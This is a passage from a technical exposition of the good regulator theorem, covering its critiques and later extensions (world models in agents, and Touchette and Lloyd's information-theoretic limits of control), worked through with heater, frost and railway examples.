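*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* derives the same result from the concavity of entropy. Suppose that in state d the regulator makes response r₁ with probability λ and r₂ otherwise. Let p be the distribution of outcomes if it always made r₁ in that state, and q the distribution if it always made r₂, with its behaviour in every other state unchanged. The actual distribution is a mixture of p and q, so its entropy is at least the weighted average of H(p) and H(q). The smaller of H(p) and H(q) is no greater than that average, so at least one of the fixed responses is as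 good as the mixture. If p and q differ, the mixture's entropy is above the average, so the better fixed response is strictly better than the mixture.

For the random-heat regulator at 0 °C, always using high would give 0 bits and always using medium would give 1 bit. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives 0.811 bits, which is more than their average of 0.5 bits.

Mixing two responses makes regulation worse even when they are equally good. Suppose a house can only be 15 °C on cold days and 25 °C on hot days, while on mild days the owner can choose either temperature. Cold and hot days each make up 35% of the year, and mild days make up 30%. If the owner always chooses 15 °C on mild days, the house is at 15 °C 65% of the time and at 25 °C 35% of the time, so the entropy of the temperature, H(E), is 0.934 bits. Always choosing 25 °C gives the same entropy. Tossing a coin each mild day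 makes the two temperatures equally common and raises H(E) to 1 bit.

Conant and Ashby conclude that a designer looking for the best regulator need only search among mappings. The heater example has 4³ = 64 mappings, so a designer could try them all.

### What the proof assumes

The distribution p(D) has to be stable, because the best mapping can depend on it. On mild days, the owner should choose 15 °C if cold days become more common than hot ones, and 25 °C if hot days become more common. Conant and Ashby allow for slow change. The theorem then holds over any period when p(D) is roughly constant, and the mapping changes from one period to the next. Finding the best mapping requires knowing p(D), but the theorem does not cover how a regulator or its designer might learn it.

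The proof also gives the regulator full access to D, since the regulator may assign a separate response to every state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that receives information about the disturbances by some route, then prove a result about one that responds directly to the system's state, without mentioning the change. If the heater's sensor cannot distinguish 0 °C from 5 °C, the deterministic regulator in the table is impossible. The best remaining choice is high for both temperatures and low at 10 °C, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the indoor temperature. Later repairs of the theorem cover regulators with partial information.

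A third assumption is that D and R together determine the outcome. If someone leaves a door open at random, even an optimal regulator can produce different outcomes in the same weather, so H(E|D) = 0 no longer holds. The shorter argument still shows that some mapping is optimal, because it compares distributions of outcomes rather than single outcomes.

Finally, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. This fails in Ashby's first table, where R can force *a*, *b* or *c* and each gives zero entropy. It also fails for the house with the mild days when cold and hot days are equally common. Conant and Ashby made the assumption only to simplify the proof, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops it.

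The basic set-up also leaves out time. In the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader objected that the regulator never sees the outcome, that the outcome never affects the system, and that the theorem therefore doesn't cover an ordinary room thermostat. When asked for a practical example that met all these objections, the post's author replied that the set-up was a toy model. Conant and Ashby thought it was broader, because D and R can include earlier events and so allow for memory. That answers part of the complaint, but a regulator that reacts to errors in the outcome needs a separate analysis.

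### The regulator that never responds

The theorem doesn't require the mapping h to give different responses to different states. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. Here D is the position of the hole, R is the angle and E is whether the ball goes in. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. The ball always goes in, so H(E) = 0. The response is a constant function of the hole's position, so H(R|D) = 0. But the angle carries no information about where the hole is, so I(D;R) = 0.

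Under the theorem, a blind regulator therefore counts as a model of its environment. This happens when buffering is so strong that no response is needed, as on the sloping ground, or when no response would help. If the heater is broken and the indoor temperature simply follows the weather, every setting gives the same H(E), so every setting is optimal. A control knob stuck on medium regulates nothing, but it is then the simplest optimal regulator.

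Many regulators fall between the constant one and the fully informative one. Ashby's butler serves gin to one guest and sherry to either of the other two. If the three are equally likely to call, then H(R|D) = 0 and H(D|R) = 0.667 bits, because either of two guests could be the one drinking sherry. The butler's choice of drink satisfies the theorem but carries only part of his information about who called.

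### Is a mapping a model?

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the regulator is isomorphic with the system. An isomorphism normally preserves structure in both directions, so one can recover each side from the other. This requires both H(R|D) = 0 and H(D|R) = 0, but the theorem establishes only H(R|D) = 0.

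*thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a blog post, traces the problem to the paper's definition of isomorphism, under which one function is isomorphic to another if the first can be calculated from the second. A constant can be calculated from anything, so by this definition a constant function is isomorphic to every function. The post judges the theorem correct but trivial, and rejects as false the conclusion that a regulator needs a model. A regulator may be able to respond optimally without using the state of the environment, and that state may be impossible to recover from the response.

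Wentworth objects that even a perfectly informative mapping falls far short of a model. When people build a model, they reconstruct a system's variables, parameters or structure from some information about it. The regulator in Conant and Ashby's proof already has the state as its input. It could output that state unchanged, as a wire from the outdoor sensor to the heater would, and still count as a model of a system of any complexity.

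Wentworth thinks that Conant and Ashby probably meant something slightly stronger. If the regulator receives raw data from which it could work out D exactly, then every optimal regulator without idle randomness behaves as if it first worked out D and then chose its response from D alone. This is still a claim about behaviour, so the regulator may contain no component that works out D, just as someone can read the right setting off a printed chart without knowing how it was calculated. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* likewise says that results of this kind constrain the relation between inputs and outputs but leave the internal structure open.

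The paper's wording has made these problems harder to see. The mathematician John Baez wrote in a 2016 blog post that he got stuck on it because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and does not clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, so he offered a guess at its core. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats the criticism that "model" and "goodness" are too loosely defined.

### Reliably bad outcomes

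Entropy does not distinguish a good outcome from a bad one. A heater that always brings the house to 45 °C has H(E) = 0 and counts as optimal. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, but they drop it when they choose entropy as their measure.

Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion for a possible defence, that the hard part may be confining the outcome to a narrow range, and where that range lies is a matter of choice. This is right for Ashby's first table, where R can force any of three letters equally well, but wrong when the good outcomes are harder to hold steady than the bad ones.

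Suppose a cellar stays at 8 °C with its heater off. With the heater on, it reaches 20 °C on calm days but only 17 °C on windy days, which are one in five. The temperature has an entropy of 0.722 bits if the heater is always on or is turned off only on windy days, and zero if it is always off. The optimal regulator is therefore a heater that never runs, which counts as a model of the wind under the theorem.

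Wentworth regards the use of entropy as a choice rather than an error, since one can replace it with a measure of how desirable each outcome is. This replacement makes the result easier to prove. If each state has some response that leads to a good outcome, then choosing one such response per state gives a mapping that always succeeds. But the easier proof also makes it clearer that the mapping need not be a model.

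### The title and the result

Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator, but their proof covers only the simplest of the optimal ones. The random-fan regulator is not a function of the weather, yet it holds the house at 20 °C as well as the deterministic one does. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators in their comments on the theorem and call them unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper does not strictly show what its title claims, and credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing this earlier.

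Calling the other regulators unnecessarily complex is questionable. Thobani observes that a regulator with the smallest H(R|D) may not be the simplest to design, since removing noise can take more work than leaving it in. If a loose contact makes the fan switch on at random, someone has to repair the contact to make the regulator "simpler". The theorem also does not apply to regulators that are good but not optimal, such as a slightly erratic heater that may still keep a house comfortable for years.

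Conant and Ashby nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. They told designers that they now had to build a model, and neurologists that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must model its environment. Many later writers have followed them. Thobani cites psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who treat the theorem as proof that good control needs an internal model. One group uses it to support the idea that the brain simulates possible futures, though a mapping from present states to responses does not simulate futures.

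*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still presents the claim in Conant and Ashby's title as the theorem's result. It argues that the theorem cannot show that machines are conscious, since a thermostat also contains a model "in the relevant sense" and nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious. The conclusion is right, but the argument need not grant that a thermostat contains a model, because the theorem does not establish that regulators contain models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) more cautiously describes the model as Conant and Ashby's interpretation of their theorem, and adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

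The theorem's conclusion about randomness still holds. For a fixed table and a stable p(D), a regulator with full access to D gains nothing by varying its response to the same state, and it does worse whenever the variation spreads the outcomes. Engineers and biologists could use this to test whether a regulator can be improved. If D and R together fix the outcome and H(E|D) is greater than zero, some other regulator could achieve a lower H(E). The test requires D to include everything relevant, because a heater that seems to behave randomly at 5 °C may be responding to unrecorded wind.

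## When does a regulator contain a model of its surroundings?

Under the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby, a regulator can be as simple as a wire from a sensor to a heater. To show that a regulator contains a model, one has to define what counts as a model and find conditions under which a regulator needs one. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth repairs the theorem by considering what a regulator has to remember. Others have since studied how an observer can interpret a regulator's internal states, or what its choices among many goals reveal.

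### Responding to incomplete evidence

Wentworth first removes the regulator's direct view of the environment state, D. The regulator receives only a reading, S, which may be consistent with several states. For each reading s, the posterior distribution p(d|s) gives the probability of each state given that reading.

Wentworth also replaces minimal entropy with expected utility. Each outcome has a number for how desirable it is, and the regulator has to make the average of that number as high as possible. A heater that always brings the house to 45 °C therefore no longer counts as a success. If u(d,r) is the average utility of response r in state d, the best response to the reading s is the one that maximises

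Σ p(d|s) u(d,r)

where the sum runs over the states d. The reading enters this formula only through the posterior. Two readings with the same posterior pose the same problem, so a response that is best for one is best for the other. A regulator could still treat them differently when two responses are equally good, but Wentworth excludes this as unnecessary complexity, much as Conant and Ashby excluded idle randomness. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function of the posterior.

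With entropy, unlike with utilities, the best response to one reading can depend on the responses to other readings, as in the house where the better choice on mild days depended on the rest of the year. Wentworth was therefore unsure whether the result also held for minimal entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that it does by extending its concavity argument to pairs of readings with the same posterior.

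Like the original theorem, this result concerns only behaviour, so a printed chart of responses would satisfy it.

### Storing evidence before the task is known

Wentworth's main change is that the regulator learns which task it faces only after it has received the reading S and stored some information from it in M. Its response can depend on M and the task, but not directly on S. M must hold as little information as possible while still allowing the best response in every task.

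Suppose a controller reads its instruments at dusk and learns at midnight which of three things it has to protect from frost: some seedlings, the water pipes or a garden path. There are eight equally likely readings, so each carries 3 bits. They form four pairs, and the two readings in a pair differ only in wind direction, which doesn't affect frost here. The probability of frost is 10%, 30%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

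Protecting the seedlings costs a fifth of the damage that frost would do to them, so it is worthwhile when the probability of frost is above 20%. For the pipes the cost is half the damage, and for the path it is three quarters. The best responses are:

| Probability of frost | Protect seedlings? | Protect pipes? | Protect path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | no | no |
| 30% | yes | no | no |
| 60% | yes | yes | no |
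| 90% | yes | yes | yes |

If the task is always to protect the pipes, the controller only has to remember whether the probability is above 50%, which takes one bit. If any of the three tasks may come up, it needs two bits, because no two rows of the table are the same. It never needs the third bit, the wind direction.

The general proof has the same two parts. If two posteriors require different responses in some task, they must produce different states in the store. Otherwise the regulator would respond the same way to both and be wrong for at least one. Two readings with the same posterior require the same responses in every task, so a store that distinguished them would hold more information than necessary. Wentworth calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, for every pair of different posteriors, the best responses to them differ in at least one task. With such a set, the store and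 the posterior determine each other, so the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. Conant and Ashby's theorem established only one direction.

However, a store that determines the posterior need not determine the environment. In the example, the uncertainty about frost is 0.998 bits before dusk. The two-bit store reduces it by only 0.301 bits because the instruments are poor. The one-bit store for the pipes reduces it by 0.232 bits. The second bit of storage therefore adds 0.069 bits of information about frost, but without it the controller would sometimes make the wrong choice for the seedlings or the path.

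### How much the repair assumes

If nothing limited its storage, the controller could keep the whole reading, including wind direction, and it could use a chart and store only its decision if it knew the task at dusk. The richness condition is more demanding than limited storage or an unknown task. Each task in the example separates the probabilities at one threshold, so telling apart a hundred different frost probabilities would take 99 such tasks. With fewer tasks, the controller needs only a rough version of the posterior. The condition also assumes much of the conclusion, since it requires every difference between posteriors to matter for some task.

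The theorem also does not specify how the controller stores the posterior. The controller could store a belief, such as "60%", or a list of instructions, such as "yes, yes, no", that identifies the same row of the table.

Later results do not require perfect decisions or the smallest possible store. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to do well in several environments without being told which one it is in. For example, two houses have the same thermometer, but one has its heating control wired backwards, so they need opposite settings at the same reading. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must therefore reach that reading with different memories. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference from 0, for identical distributions of memories, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. If the agent's shortfall in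 each house is a tenth of the loss from a wrong setting, adjusted for delay and for the chance of reaching that reading, their theorem implies a difference of at least 0.8. If one setting is good enough in both houses, the theorem does not require the memories to differ.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that classical results show an optimal controller can work from beliefs, but not that it must. Nayebi tests agents with bets on future observations and assumes only that they do well on average. Suppose an agent's chance of winning is 10% below the best possible. When the odds are 90 to 10, it can choose the less likely side at most 11% of the time. When they are 55 to 45, it can do so up to 55% of the time, so the bet reveals little about what it has remembered. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals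 never test.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

An ordinary thermostat has one task and almost no memory, so these results give little reason to expect it to contain a model. Virgo and colleagues reach a different answer because they define "having a model" differently. Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can treat its internal states as beliefs about the environment and those beliefs change consistently as new evidence arrives.

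In one definition, the regulator is a machine whose internal state determines its action and which moves to a new state after each sensor reading. The observer chooses a "good set" of acceptable combinations of regulator state and environment state. The machine is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the system never leaves that part once inside. Such a part is called a regulating set.

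For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per time step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the new temperature is 19 °C or below, turns it off at 21 °C or above, and leaves it alone at 20 °C. The aim is to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C. If the heater is on at 19 °C, the system goes through this cycle:

on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19

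These four combinations form a regulating set. The observer finds the belief that goes with "on" by listing the temperatures that occur with it, 19 and 20 °C. The temperatures that occur with "off" are 20 and 21 °C.

A new belief must include every state that the previous belief and the new evidence leave possible. Suppose the thermostat's belief is "19 or 20 °C" and the heater is on, so the room should be at 20 or 21 °C at the next step. If the sensor then indicates 21 °C or above, the room must be at 21 °C. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21 °C", includes that temperature. If the sensor indicates 20 °C instead, the thermostat stays on and its belief returns to "19 or 20 °C". This is less precise than the evidence allows, but the definition permits this kind of forgetting because the belief still includes 20 °C.

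Virgo and colleagues prove that this construction always works. A set of combinations is closed exactly when the beliefs read from it pass the test, because both conditions require every possible next state to be on the new list. Every good regulator therefore has a model, as they define both terms. The proof covers feedback, partial information and systems that regulate their own internal state, such as body temperature. It doesn't rely on the extra assumptions of the internal model principle, a related theorem in control engineering, but it is limited to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The beliefs are lists of possible states without probabilities.

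A system can pass this test without any visible internal map because the observer supplies one. The thermostat contains only a switch, and the observer adds the list of temperatures for each position. A doorstop is an extreme case: it has a single internal state, so its "belief" is one fixed list. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes with every clue. They do not offer a measure of the difference, but mutual information is a natural candidate. Over the thermostat's cycle, the switch carries 0.5 bits of information about the room temperature, while the doorstop's single state carries no information.

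Whether a regulator counts as having a model also depends on the observer's choices of boundary, goal and regulating set. The same thermostat would work in many other rooms, and under the theorem it counts as having a model of each one. This makes the result very general, but we learn little about what is inside a particular regulator from knowing that it has a model in this sense.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

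Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, look for a model in how an agent pursues many different goals. Their world model is a table of transition probabilities, the chances that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent always sees the current state and does not act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall", and may include alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

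The agent's choices between alternatives reveal the probabilities. Suppose a robot has to press a stiff button that works 70% of the time. It can commit to one of two results from ten presses, "at most r successes" or "more than r successes". The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. An observer who sees the robot switch at r = 7 can infer that the button works about seven times in ten.

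For an agent that is not quite optimal, the change may come slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 when n = 100 and 0.024 when n = 1,000. Even for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may fail most of the time, the bound is 0.071 when n = 1,000. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability, so an agent may do well without knowing about them.

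They also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. In their experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main premise. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

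These premises differ from Conant and Ashby's, which involve one aim and one step, and Richens and colleagues do not accept a deterministic response as evidence of a model. They also differ from Wentworth's because they do not require the agent to be optimal or save storage, and they let it see the current state. The model therefore describes how the environment changes, not what state it is in. The theorem shows that the agent's policy, meaning its full pattern of choices, contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

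*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. An agent that tossed a coin for every such choice could reach δ = ½, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that cannot see the full state, including those that see nothing. Because the goals still refer to the hidden states, even an agent that sees nothing has to know the odds to choose well at the start, though it may then succeed without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

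### What would count against each claim

The three meanings of "model" call for different evidence.

| Source | A regulator has a model if | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | its store and the posterior determine each other | two posteriors leave the same state in the store, or one posterior leaves two |
| Virgo and colleagues | an observer can give it beliefs that update consistently and always meet the goal | every starting point eventually leads outside the good set |
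| Richens and colleagues | its choices reveal the transition probabilities | it would make the same choices in environments with different probabilities |

The claim that every good regulator has a model is false in Wentworth's sense of "model", because the controller that only ever protects the pipes is a counterexample. It is also false in the sense of Richens and colleagues, where agents with one-step goals are counterexamples. It is true in the sense of Virgo and colleagues, and no successful regulator could refute it. A particular attribution of a model can still be refuted. For example, if an observer interprets "off" as "the room is at 21 °C", a single step with the heater off at 20 °C shows that the interpretation is wrong.

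### The agent structure problem

None of these results settles whether a system that reliably steers outcomes must contain a separate part that represents the world. Researchers call this question the agent structure problem. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) offers the working hypothesis that agent structure would include a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of what the agent values. The paper describes the problem as not yet precise enough to be a conjecture.

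The same post gives two reasons why good performance alone is not enough. Someone who keeps a hand on the left wall will get out of any maze without loops, and needs no map. A regulator can also use a look-up table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. Such a table can copy any successful behaviour over a limited time, but it grows very quickly. With two possible readings per step, it needs about a million rows for histories of 20 steps. The post therefore proposes considering only regulators with short descriptions, in the hope that those that still perform well in many environments must have some of the structure. It is not yet known whether this is true.

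*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) requires a solution to show that the world model is a distinct subsystem that interacts with the rest of the system only through a limited interface. A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had a world model gets "no credit". Conant and Ashby's theorem does not meet this standard. Wentworth's repair of the theorem comes closer because it describes the contents of an internal store, but it assumes that the regulator has a separate store.

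Readers of that post proposed counterexamples. A virus can steer a large population towards coughing without any world model, but it does not steer reliably, because it stops working once people become immune or develop a vaccine. One commenter proposed a harder case, a program that repeatedly draws possible models of the world, improves its plan a little against them and keeps only the plan. The commenter argued that this program would eventually reach the same plan as one with an explicit model, without ever holding an overall model of the world in memory. It would generally need more computation, and the commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

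## How much disorder can one bit of sensing remove?

Each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what control without information can remove. Touchette and Lloyd proved this in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). In 2004, they gave a new proof and defined more carefully what control without information can do.

Touchette's master's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000), illustrates the idea with a railway signalman. Two tracks run into one, and a set of points connects only one of them at a time. If trains are equally likely to come from either track, the signalman needs one bit of information per train to set the points correctly. With eight equally likely tracks, he needs three bits. If the tracks merge without points, every train still ends up on the same line,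 but the signalman needs no information about where it came from.

### The same system before and after

In this section, D is the state of a system before the controller acts and E is the system's state afterwards. For a heated room, D might be the indoor temperature at the start of an hour and E the temperature at the end. The controller's state, R, selects an action, and each action has fixed probabilities p(e|d,r) of turning state d into state e. The measure of success is the entropy removed, H(D) − H(E).

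An action that only rearranges the states, such as cooling a room by two degrees whatever its temperature, leaves the entropy unchanged. An action that merges several states into one, such as sending a train onto the same track whichever track it arrived on, lowers the entropy. An action with random effects can raise it.

### What the controller misses and what it cannot fix

A heating system can fail because its thermometer rounds to the nearest five degrees or because its boiler gives more heat on some days than on others at the same setting. Touchette and Lloyd separate these failures with two conditional entropies:

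- sensor loss, H(D|R), is the uncertainty about the starting state that remains once the controller's state is known;
- control loss, H(E|D,R), is the uncertainty about the final state that remains even when both the starting state and the action are known.

A system is perfectly observable when the sensor loss is zero. The matching condition for control has two parts. A system is perfectly controllable from state d if, for every possible target e, some action turns d into e with certainty. In terms of entropy, this is true if and only if there is some way of choosing actions in state d, p(r|d), such that every final state has a positive probability and

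H(E|D=d,R) = 0

To see why, suppose both parts hold. Zero entropy means each action in use has only one possible result. Since every final state sometimes occurs, each must be the certain result of at least one action. Conversely, if every target has an action that reaches it with certainty, a controller that sometimes uses each of these actions satisfies both parts.

A controller can take a perfectly observable and perfectly controllable system from any state to any chosen target without error. Zero control loss alone does not guarantee this. A heater with its knob stuck on medium may have a perfectly predictable effect, but it can bring a room at 15 °C to only one temperature.

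For a whole system, Touchette and Lloyd average the control loss over the starting states and take the lowest value that any choice of actions can achieve. They prove that this average is at most H(Z), where Z is the random noise that acts on the system along with the controller. The starting state D, the action R and the noise Z together fix the outcome E, so once D and R are known, only uncertainty about Z can make E uncertain. The loss can be smaller than H(Z) because some noise has no effect on the outcome. For example, a gust of wind may rattle a window without changing the room's temperature. The control loss equals I(E;Z|D,R), the information that E gives about Z once D and R are known. Perfect control therefore requires E to be independent of Z given D and R.

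### What a blind controller can do

A blind controller's action is independent of D. The controller may always take the same action or choose among several at random, but choosing at random leaves the outcome at least as uncertain as always taking the best of them. This follows from the same concavity argument used for the good regulator theorem.

Ear plugs are blind regulators because they reduce the sound that reaches the ear without any information about it. The padding in noise-cancelling headphones does the same, but the headphones also measure the incoming sound and play an inverted copy that cancels much of it. This extra reduction depends on information about the sound, and only the blind reduction remains when the cancelling is switched off.

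The bound uses a blind baseline, B, which is the largest amount of entropy that any one action can remove from any starting distribution:

B = max [H(D) − H(E)], over all fixed actions and all distributions of D

For a system with finitely many states, B is never negative, because when all the states are equally likely at the start, the entropy is already at its maximum and no action can raise it. The same is true of a continuous system confined to a limited range. Touchette and Lloyd nevertheless use a negative baseline for some chaotic systems, because they consider only the distributions that typically occur under control, and every available action spreads those out.

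### The bound and its proof

The theorem states that

H(D) − H(E) ≤ B + I(D;R)

Its proof compares a sighted controller with a blind one. When the sighted controller takes a particular action, the system behaves as it would under a blind controller that always takes that action, except that it starts from a narrower range of states.

1. Take the occasions when the controller's state is r. The starting states on those occasions have the distribution p(d|r), and the controller applies the same action to all of them.
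2. No fixed action can remove more than B bits from any starting distribution, and p(d|r) is one of the possible starting distributions. Therefore H(E|R=r) ≥ H(D|R=r) − B.
3. This is true for every r, so it is also true on average: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − B.
4. Conditioning never raises entropy on average, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R). Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D|R) − B.
5. Subtracting both sides from H(D) gives H(D) − H(E) ≤ H(D) − H(D|R) + B, and H(D) − H(D|R) is I(D;R).

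The railway points can only rearrange the possible states, so B is zero and the signalman needs one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. For the merging tracks, B is one bit, so removing that uncertainty requires no information.

The proof does not require the controller to have a sensor. Touchette points out that a controller might calculate the system's present state from what it already knows about the system's past. Its actions would still share information with D, so it counts as sighted. The bound includes this shared information regardless of how the controller obtained it.

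The bound can be rearranged as I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − H(E) − B. If a system loses more entropy than any blind action could remove, its controller must have at least as much information about the system as the excess. This conclusion is weaker than saying that the controller contains a model, since a single wire can carry information. But it assumes less than the theorems on models do, because the controller need not be optimal, sparing with its memory or able to pursue many goals.

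### Ashby's inequality with a definite K

Step 4 of the proof is Ashby's inequality with buffering, H(E) ≥ H(D|R) − K, where K is now the blind baseline B. Ashby had to assume that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, whereas Step 3 derives it from what the actions can do.

When the actions have no random effects, the two definitions of buffering agree. Let k be the largest number of states that any action turns into the same state. A fixed action makes E a function of D, so the entropy it removes is H(D|E), the uncertainty about the starting state once the final state is known. At most k starting states can lead to a given final state, so H(D|E) is at most log k. An action that merges k states removes exactly log k when those states are equally likely at the start and no others occur. So B = log k, which is Ashby's K.

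This helps with the objection that someone can make Ashby's law fit any counterexample by choosing a large enough K. Here K depends only on the available actions, so an investigator can work it out before measuring how well the regulator performs. A marble in a bowl has a large K because of the bowl's shape, not because its resting place turned out to be constant. However, a large K weakens the limit, and in some systems the bound rules nothing out.

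### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The bound is false if we compare a sighted controller with the best blind controller facing the same starting distribution, as an example in Touchette's thesis shows. This comparison may seem fairer, and the 2000 statement of the theorem did not rule it out, since it described the baseline only as the largest decrease in entropy that open-loop control can achieve.

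A box has sixteen positions in a row and contains one particle, which is equally likely to be in any of them, so H(D) is 4 bits. A piston can push towards either end. If it pushes left and the particle is in the left half, the particle ends up in the leftmost position. If the particle is in the right half, the same push leaves it free to move, and it is equally likely to end up in any position. Pushing right has the mirror-image effect.

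Suppose that a sensor gives one bit of information, which half the particle is in, and the piston always pushes towards that end. The particle finishes in the leftmost or the rightmost position, each half the time, so H(E) is 1 bit and the controller has removed 3 bits. A blind piston that always pushes left moves the particle to the leftmost position if it starts in the left half, but otherwise leaves it equally likely to be in any position. H(E) is then 2.83 bits, so the blind piston removes only 1.17 bits. Adding the one bit of sensing to 1.17 bits gives 2.17 bits, which is less than the 3 bits removed with the sensor.

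The mistake is judging the blind push by a starting distribution that the sighted controller never acts on. After the sensor shows "left", the particle is in one of eight positions, and a push to the left removes all 3 bits of remaining uncertainty. A blind piston would do equally well if the particle always started in the left half, so B is at least 3 bits. Adding the one bit from the sensor gives a bound of at least 4 bits, which the controller does not exceed.

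Touchette notes that, for a particular controller, it is enough to consider the actual starting distribution and the narrower distributions p(d|r) that follow each reading, since the proof uses only these. In the box, this gives a baseline of exactly 3 bits.

One bit of information therefore lets a controller remove at most one bit more disorder than the best blind action could remove from its most favourable start. The familiar summary, that one bit of information gives at most one bit of control, leaves out this baseline. The limit does not hold against a blind piston acting on the same particle, where the sighted piston removes 1.83 bits more with only one bit of information.

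### A controlled bit

The simplest example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, leaving the bit alone and flipping it. Neither action merges states, so B is zero and any reduction in entropy must come from information. To end with a 0, the controller reads the bit and flips it only if it is 1.

With a perfect sensor, the bit always ends at 0. If it was equally likely to start at 0 or 1, the controller has gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy. The bound is therefore tight, meaning no smaller limit would hold for every controller.

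Now suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The bit ends at 1 exactly when the reading is wrong, so H(E) is the entropy of a 90/10 distribution, 0.469 bits, whatever the starting distribution was. If the bit was fair to begin with, the controller has removed 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The information in the reading is also 0.531 bits, so the controller has used all of it to reduce entropy.

After this first correction, the bit is 0 with probability 90%. If the controller repeats the procedure with a new, independent reading, that reading carries 0.211 bits of information about the bit. But the result is another 90/10 distribution, so the controller removes no entropy. The same happens with any bit that starts out 90/10.

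When the reading is 0, the bit is actually 1 in only 1.2% of cases. But a reading of 1 is right only half the time, because the bits are usually 0 and false readings of 1 are as common as true ones. After a reading of 1, the bit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the controller flips it. No rule for choosing between these two actions based on a single reading does better. The readings give the controller more information about some bits than about others, but it can't use that information to lower the overall uncertainty.

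If the bit is even more predictable at the start, acting on the sensor does harm.

| Chance that the bit starts at 0 | H(D), bits | Information sensed, bits | H(E), bits | Entropy removed, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.469 | −0.388 |

In the last row, the bit is wrong 1% of the time before the controller acts and 10% of the time afterwards. A controller that took no readings and left the bit alone would do much better. A designer could have the controller take three independent readings before acting and follow the majority. The majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the controller would remove 0.816 bits of entropy from a bit that starts out equally likely to be 0 or 1.

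A sensor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. If the controller follows the same rule with the wrong sensor, the bit always ends at 1, so H(E) is zero. This counts as complete success under the entropy bound, even though the aim was to end with a 0.

### Efficiency

To measure how much of its information a controller puts to use, Touchette and Lloyd divide the improvement over blind control by the information gathered:

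η = [H(D) − H(E) − B] / I(D;R)

A controller is called optimal when η = 1, the largest value the theorem allows. For the bit with the unreliable sensor, η is 1 when the bit starts out fair and 0 when it starts out 90/10. When it starts out 99/1, η is about −16, because the sensor provides little information and acting on it raises the entropy a lot.

The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 formula compares the final entropies under open-loop and closed-loop control. For the box with the piston, it gives an efficiency of 1.83 if the baseline is the best blind push from the actual starting distribution. With the baseline that the theorem requires, the same controller has an efficiency of zero, even though its sensor is clearly useful. A value of η below 1 therefore does not always mean that the same readings could be used better, and reports of η should state the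 baseline.

The ratio is more informative when B is zero, as it is for the controlled bit. The next table starts with a fair bit and compares an unreliable sensor with an unreliable actuator, which does the opposite of the selected action 10% of the time. All figures except the efficiency are in bits.

| What fails 10% of the time | Sensor loss | Control loss | Information gathered | H(E) | Entropy removed | Efficiency |
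|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |
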